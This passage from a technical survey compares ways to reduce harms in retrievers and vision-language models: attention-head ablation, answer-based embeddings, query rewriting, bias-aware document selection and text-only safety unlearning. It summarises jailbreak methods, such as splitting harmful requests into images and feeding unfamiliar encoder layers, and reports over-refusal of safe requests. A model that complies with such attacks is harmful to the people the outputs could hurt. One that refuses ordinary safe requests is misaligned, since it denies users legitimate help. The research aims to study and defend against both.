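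The November paper suggests that some of this gain has little to do with reading. The researchers compared switching off the selected heads with switching off an equal number of random heads from the same layers, using three sets of 3,166 questions with misleading text. On two sets, the number of correct answers differed by no more than five. On the hardest set, switching off the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers, or about 0.9 percentage points. The comparison used only one random choice of heads for each set, so it can't show how often a random choice would do as well. But it strengthens the case that most of these systems' errors with misleading text come from somewhere other than a few heads in the encoder.

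The results also differed by model. Switching off the selected heads helped Qwen3-VL slightly but clearly, and a version with the trigger helped Gemma 3. Switching off the heads made practically no difference to InternVL3.5. When the team repeated the whole search on InternVL3.5, they selected largely different heads in the deepest layer, so that model may have no small group of heads to find.

### Embedding the answer instead of the question

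LLM2Vec-Gen, from BehnamGhader and colleagues, starts with a chat model and is meant to keep that model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, whereas the repairs so far try to remove something from an encoder. LLM2Vec-Gen's vector for a question represents the answer the chat model would probably give.

Ordinary contrastive training does not reward an encoder for keeping information about refusals. Suppose the training data pair "how do I pick a lock" with a guide to picking locks. Moving the question's vector towards the guide's lowers the loss. If the question's vector instead represented "I can't help with that", it would lie close to the vectors of other refused questions and far from the guide's. The loss penalises both, because it pulls each question towards its own document and pushes different questions' documents apart. Training therefore favours the subject of the question over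 the model's likely response to it. BehnamGhader and colleagues describe the result as a new space that no longer matches the one in which the model represents its responses.

LLM2Vec-Gen avoids this by training on the model's own answers:

1. The chat model answers 160,000 questions. The human-written answers in the original dataset play no part.
2. An encoder made from the same chat model, without labelled data, turns each answer into a vector e.
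3. The method adds ten special tokens to the end of each question. The chat model processes the whole sequence, and small trainable networks turn its internal vectors for those ten tokens into a single embedding ê.
4. Training brings ê close to e, and also requires the chat model to be able to reconstruct the answer from the ten tokens.

The total loss is

L = ‖e − ê‖² − Σ log P(next word of the answer | the ten tokens and the words so far)

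The chat model's weights stay frozen, and training changes only the special tokens and the small networks. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took about three and a half hours on two graphics processors. The trained system processes each question once, without having to write an answer. The second part of the loss also lets a developer turn an embedding back into text to check what it represents.

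The reduction in harmful retrieval is modest. BehnamGhader and colleagues measured how often a matching harmful passage reached the top five results on AdvBench-IR, and report a reduction of up to 22.6%. They also report an improvement of 9.2 percentage points over the encoder that supplied the target vectors. If both figures describe the same model, a harmful passage still reached the top five for about 32% of queries, down from about 41%.

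At least two things probably explain why so much remains. Chat models don't refuse every harmful request, and an answer that complies will lie close to harmful passages. Refusals also often name their subject, so "I can't help you build a bomb" may be closer to a page about bombs than to most of Wikipedia.

Documents could also be a problem, because LLM2Vec-Gen embeds each one with an instruction to summarise it. If the chat model would refuse to summarise a dangerous passage, the passage's vector would represent a refusal too, and might end up close to the vector of the refused question it answers.

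The method doesn't seem to reduce performance on general tasks much. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it scored 61.9 on a 41-task version of MTEB, compared with 56.8 for the encoder that supplied its targets. Its retrieval score was about the same (43.3 against 42.7), and with a 4-billion-parameter model it was slightly lower (39.8 against 41.1). The method closes more than 60% of the gap to encoders trained with labelled pairs, though those encoders are still better overall.

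Embedding the likely answer to a query could handle some sensitive searches better than redirecting them to harmless content. If someone searches "I want to end my life", a well-trained chat model would probably suggest a crisis line, so the embedding of its answer should lie near pages that offer help. But the encoder would also make dangerous material harder to find, without any notice, for security researchers and content moderators who need it.

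## Repairs made outside the encoder

A developer can't always change the encoder. A company may offer it only as an online service, or other products may depend on its vectors staying the same. The developer can still change the query before the encoder receives it, choose among the documents it retrieves, or retrain the language model that writes the answer.

### Rewriting the query

Many RAG systems have a language model rewrite each question before the search. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also weakens the preferences for short, early, literal and repetitive text that Fayyaz and colleagues had found in retrievers. For each preference, they ran 200 of Fayyaz and colleagues' document pairs through six retrievers.

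The simplest method rewords the question. A second method, HyDE, has the language model write a passage that might answer the question, then searches with that passage instead. A third, Query2Doc, adds the generated passage to the question. The researchers also tried HyDE and Query2Doc with a language model they had first trained on the article behind each pair of documents.

The table gives the average size of t, which is the average preference divided by its standard error. The last two columns show how often two of the retrievers picked the document with the answer on Fayyaz and colleagues' harder test, which combines all four preferences.

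| Method | Average t | Harder test, Contriever | Harder test, CoCo-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 8.72 | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Reworded question | 4.02 | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| HyDE | 6.95 | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| Query2Doc | 6.15 | 3.2% | 18.0% |
| HyDE, trained on the article | 6.78 | 5.2% | 26.0% |
| Query2Doc, trained on the article | 6.07 | 3.6% | 19.2% |

Rewording cut the t-statistic by more than half but hardly helped on the harder test. Goyal and colleagues think rewording mostly masks the preferences by making the scores noisier. Suppose a retriever scores short documents 0.05 higher on average, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.10. Over 200 pairs, t is about 7.1. If rewording doubles the standard deviation, t falls to about 3.5, but the average difference is still 0.05.

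Their evidence is the correlation between each document's score and features such as its length. Rewording lowered the correlation with length by only 10%, compared with 56% for HyDE, and raised the correlations with repetition and the position of the answer. The changes for repetition and literal matching are a little hard to interpret because both features depend on the words in the query, so a new query changes the feature as well as the score. CoCo-DR's results are another reason to distrust t. HyDE nearly doubled CoCo-DR's average t, from 4.09 to 7.66, yet CoCo-DR gained far more on the harder test than the other retrievers did.

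HyDE's gains may come partly from the language model's ability to produce the answer without a search. If its invented passage names the right publisher of a video game, the search will find pages that name the same publisher. If the passage names the wrong publisher, the search could favour pages with the same mistake. The versions trained on the article also have an advantage that a real system wouldn't, since nobody knows before the search which article to train on.

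Goyal and colleagues conclude that query rewriting can reduce literal matching, but that correcting the preference for early text probably requires changing the retriever. Their results are less clear-cut, because Query2Doc cut t for early text by 47%, and HyDE with the extra training cut the correlation by 54%. They measured only retrieval, so we don't know how much any of these methods would improve a chatbot's answers.

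### Choosing among the retrieved documents

Kim and colleagues balanced a RAG system's answers by retraining its encoder. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use the same encoder, GTE-base, but leave it unchanged. They object that retraining requires a special dataset and many repeated experiments, and that it gives only rough control over which documents come back, especially when the system retrieves several at once. Their method, FARO, selects and orders the documents after retrieval:

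1. Divide the documents into two groups, such as biographies of women and biographies of men, and retrieve candidates from both.
2. Run the system with many different mixes of the two groups at each position in the prompt, and measure the bias of the answers. With five documents, this took 243 mixes.
3. Fit a linear model to the results.
4. Use the model to choose the most relevant documents whose predicted bias is within 0.1 of zero.

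The linear model extends the one from Kim and colleagues to several documents:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + ... + wₖEₖ + b

Here R is the bias of the answers and Eₚ is the bias of the documents at position p. The weight wₚ is how strongly the answers follow that position, and b covers the rest, including the language model's own leaning. To choose documents, FARO gives each candidate an adjusted score for each position:

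adjusted score = relevance − c × wₚ × a

where a is +1 for a document about a woman and −1 for one about a man, and c sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a page about a man has a relevance of 0.82 and one about a woman 0.80. With wₚ = 0.6 and c = −0.05, their scores become 0.79 and 0.83, and the page about the woman takes the position. FARO tries 81 strengths and keeps the best result that meets the limit.

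Zhao and colleagues tested this on 200 political and 220 gender questions, each with two acceptable answers. The table shows the bias with five documents per question. A negative score means a liberal or male bias. Relevance is 1 if FARO chose the five most relevant of 20 candidates and 0 if it chose the five least relevant.

| Language model | Politics, before and after | Relevance | Gender, before and after | Relevance |
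|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.25, 0.04 | 1.00 | −0.66, −0.13 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14, −0.13 | 1.00 | −0.42, −0.25 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.37, 0.08 | 0.89 | −0.50, −0.15 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.42, −0.04 | 0.88 | −0.48, −0.09 | 0.95 |

Across all the tests, including those with two and three documents, the measured bias was within 0.1 of zero in 17 of 24 cases. Gemma did worst, perhaps because it often refused to choose. It declined 54% of the gender questions with five documents, and each refusal counts as a bias of zero, so a low bias score for Gemma doesn't necessarily mean its answers were balanced.

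The linear model still fit fairly well with more documents, a case Kim and colleagues hadn't tested. For politics, it accounted for 90% to 99% of the variation in mixes that weren't used to fit it. But the weights were specific to each language model. Llama's answers depended most on the first documents, while Qwen's political answers depended more evenly on all five. A developer who replaces the language model would have to run the mixes again.

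FARO also needs a group label for every document and enough relevant documents in each group. Zhao and colleagues chose the documents for the same questions they had used to fit the weights, so FARO might do worse on new questions. For politics, however, they found similar weights with a second set of questions.

### Safety training in text alone

Attackers can sometimes get a multimodal model to answer a harmful request by moving part of the request into a picture. Since the model's language component processes image vectors much as it processes words, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, asked whether training that component on text alone would protect against such attacks. They froze the image encoder and the connecting layer of two LLaVA models and trained the language model with the loss

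L = −0.5 × L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep

L_harm is −log P of a harmful answer, so its minus sign in the loss trains the model to make that answer less likely. L_refuse is −log P of a refusal to the same request. L_keep measures how far the model's answers to ordinary questions have moved from the original ones. The researchers call this method "unlearning" and compare it with training on images and text together. The table shows the results for LLaVA 1.5, with success rates for two collections of attacks that combine pictures and text.

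| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV | Ordinary questions about images | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | 68.2% correct | None |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5% | 1.8% | 68.5% correct | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning, images and text | 28.5% | 21.0% | 66.4% correct | 14.7 hours |
| Fine-tuning on many kinds of image attack | 7.9% | 6.8% | 68.5% correct | 14.3 hours |

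Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that unlearning with images offers no benefit over unlearning with text alone and takes about six times as long. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the image version used one small set of harmful requests written out as pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning on a wider range of image attacks did nearly as well as the text-only method. The variety of the examples probably matters more than whether they contain images, as the researchers suggest.

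It is also doubtful that textual unlearning preserves the model's general abilities. When Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, applied it to the same LLaVA model, the model began to repeat itself and scored zero on two tests of general ability. The two teams may have used different settings. But L_harm has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering the total loss by making harmful answers ever less likely, even as this damages the model. Ordinary fine-tuning on text did much less damage to general ability, with some scores rising slightly and others falling.

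### When the danger is only in the picture

Hu and colleagues also offer an explanation for the success of text-only training. In four common safety tests, the written question was usually enough to reveal the danger. When a safety classifier flagged a picture and question together, it nearly always flagged the question alone too, so a model could pass by refusing based on the text and ignoring the picture.

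They therefore built a test of 2,241 pairs with harmless wording. One pairs a picture of drugs and syringes with a question about getting fast results with "this equipment". GPT-4o counted a response as safe if it was a refusal or included a suitable warning.

| Model | No extra training | Text-only fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 8.7% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
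| Qwen2-VL 7B | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% |

Training with images worked better than text-only training for all three models, but text-only training still gave Qwen2-VL more than four-fifths of the improvement. It therefore seems to help with some dangers that appear only in the picture. However, the test contains no harmless pairs, so a model that added a warning to everything would get a perfect score.

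Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, used a test that can detect this. It pairs the same request with a picture that makes it safe and one that makes it dangerous. These are the shares of each that Qwen2-VL handled correctly:

| Training | Dangerous pairs | Safe pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| Text only | 3.8% | 99.6% |
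| Images, with short refusals as examples | 62.1% | 64.4% |
| Images, with reasons in the example answers | 23.0% | 91.2% |

The model trained on short refusals had mostly learned to refuse requests that came with a picture. It rejected 42% of the safe requests when they came with a plain white image and 18% when they came with no picture. Adding reasons to the training examples reduced the problem, but the model then caught fewer dangerous pairs of requests and pictures.

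Text-only training made no real difference to Qwen2-VL here, which is hard to reconcile with the 67.4% in the other test. The tests use different situations, and some of the warnings that Hu and colleagues counted may have been indiscriminate. Ding and colleagues also found that text-only training protected models unevenly against harmful requests written inside a picture. The success rate of these attacks fell from 50.0% to 3.6% for LLaVA 1.5 13B, but only from 38.8% to 30.6% for InternVL2.5.

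A better image encoder might not help much with these failures. Hu and colleagues replaced the pictures in 200 pairs with captions, so the language model no longer depended on image vectors. Qwen2-VL's safe responses rose only from 16.0% to 22.5%, and InternVL2.5's fell from 17.0% to 11.5%. Some captions may have left out the dangerous detail, but the language models seem to have had trouble connecting the picture with the request even when both were text.

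Whether a model refuses a harmful request also depends on the form of the answer. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares 15,401 harmful requests in two versions, one answered in words and one by pointing to something in the image. Models refused the pointing version much less often. Further training on both versions made models refuse both more often, including in a type of situation that the training data didn't cover.

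### Image vectors from another layer

Whether safety training works can also depend on which vectors the encoder supplies. LLaVA 1.5 normally uses vectors from its image encoder's second-to-last layer. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) used vectors from other layers and paired harmless pictures with harmful written requests. LLaVA 1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision all became more likely to comply, although the researchers hadn't changed the language models. They argue that the unfamiliar vectors put the models in a situation that their safety training hadn't covered.

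They then trained LLaVA 1.5's language model with vectors from the other layers, rewarding responses that a model of human preferences scored highly. Averaged over the layers, the share of harmful responses fell from 64.6% to 38.0% on one set of requests, from 50.6% to 10.5% on another and from 62.7% to 42.4% on a third. Accuracy on ordinary questions about images hardly changed (48.7% before, 48.2% after), but it was already low because early-layer vectors are a poor substitute for the usual ones.

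The measured rates of harm may be too high, since the safety classifier flagged even a response that agreed to a dangerous request without giving any useful information. Someone using a finished chatbot can't normally choose the layer, so the result matters more to developers who skip layers to save computing time, or who replace or repair the encoder. Even if the new vectors describe the picture well, the language model may not refuse dangerous requests when it receives them. A developer who changes an encoder should therefore test refusals again, including for requests where the picture is irrelevant.

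### Instructions

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes far fewer resources than training. On 500 of Hu and colleagues' pairs, a safety prompt raised LLaVA 1.5 7B's rate of safe responses from 6.6% to 44.5%. None of the six kinds of training they tried on that model raised the rate above 35.5% on the full test. But they didn't check how often the prompt led to needless warnings about harmless pictures.

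Instructing models to disregard misleading labels has had mixed results. A warning made little difference in tests by Westerhoff and colleagues, but another team's prompt helped LLaVA 1.5. Some encoders are trained to accept instructions themselves. The encoder in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* was more accurate on photographs with misleading stickers when instructed to ignore text.

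Telling a retriever to balance its sources is unlikely to work if it scores each document separately, because balance is a property of the whole list and each score ignores the other documents. A later step has to provide the balance, as FARO does. One could also ask the language model to give both sides equal weight, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested that.

### The two levels compared

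The table compares one repair of each kind for the four harms.

| Harm and repair | What it reaches | If the other component changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias: retrain the retriever | Every system that uses the retriever, even where the new skew is unwanted | A new language model needs a different setting | Little change in retrieval quality |
| Social bias: select documents | One RAG system | A new language model needs new weights | Relevance of 0.81 to 1.00 |
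| Misleading text: switch off heads in the encoder | Mainly classifiers built on CLIP | Gains of 0 to 1.7 points in multimodal models | The encoder reads less well |
| Misleading text: warn the language model | One system | Unknown | Unknown |
| Harmful retrieval: embed the likely answer | Every search or RAG system that uses the encoder | Retrieval stays the same with a new language model | Legitimate researchers also find less |
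| Harmful retrieval: train the search agent | One agent | Unknown | Accuracy close to that of an ordinary agent |
| Wrong evidence: retrain the retriever with different wrong passages | Every system that uses the retriever | Retrieval stays the same with a new language model | Less accurate retrieval |
| Wrong evidence: rewrite the query | One system | Results vary widely between retrievers | An extra step before each search |

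An encoder repair affects more systems, but this is an advantage only if they all need the same change. It can also reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on the method. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) report in *SafeR-CLIP* that their method for making CLIP safer recovers up to 8.0% of classification accuracy compared with earlier methods, so some of the earlier loss was avoidable.

Few studies have tried both levels on the same task. For social bias, the closest comparison is Kavuri and colleagues' experiment with PaliGemma 2. Retraining the language model worked better on photographs of two people than retraining the vision encoder. For RAG, there is no direct comparison. Zhao and colleagues used the same encoder as Kim and colleagues, but they used different questions and didn't test a retrained version of the encoder.

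For misleading text, direct comparisons exist only for CLIP used as a classifier. Liu and colleagues compared switching off heads with Defense-Prefix, which adds a specially trained token to the text labels and leaves the image encoder unchanged. On photographs with added signs, switching off heads averaged 77.0% accuracy, against 70.1% for the prefix, and the two were almost equal on ordinary photographs. But blurring the text before the picture reached CLIP had worked better than an earlier head-based repair. No study here compares an encoder repair with a prompt or extra training in a multimodal language model.

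There is no direct comparison for harmful retrieval either. The study that embedded the likely answer counted harmful passages, while the one that trained a search agent counted harmful answers. Their results therefore don't show which repair would make a given system safer. For wrong evidence, Goyal and colleagues tested changes to the query but did not test a repaired retriever.

The clearest comparison concerns a different harm, violent or sexual pictures from image generators. *SafeText* (2025) describes a repair that greatly changes the text encoder's vectors for unsafe prompts but barely changes those for safe ones. This repair prevented harmful pictures better than methods that alter the part of the generator that produces the image. The result may not carry over to chatbots, because an image generator of this kind can only draw from the vectors it gets and cannot refuse a request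 as a language model can.
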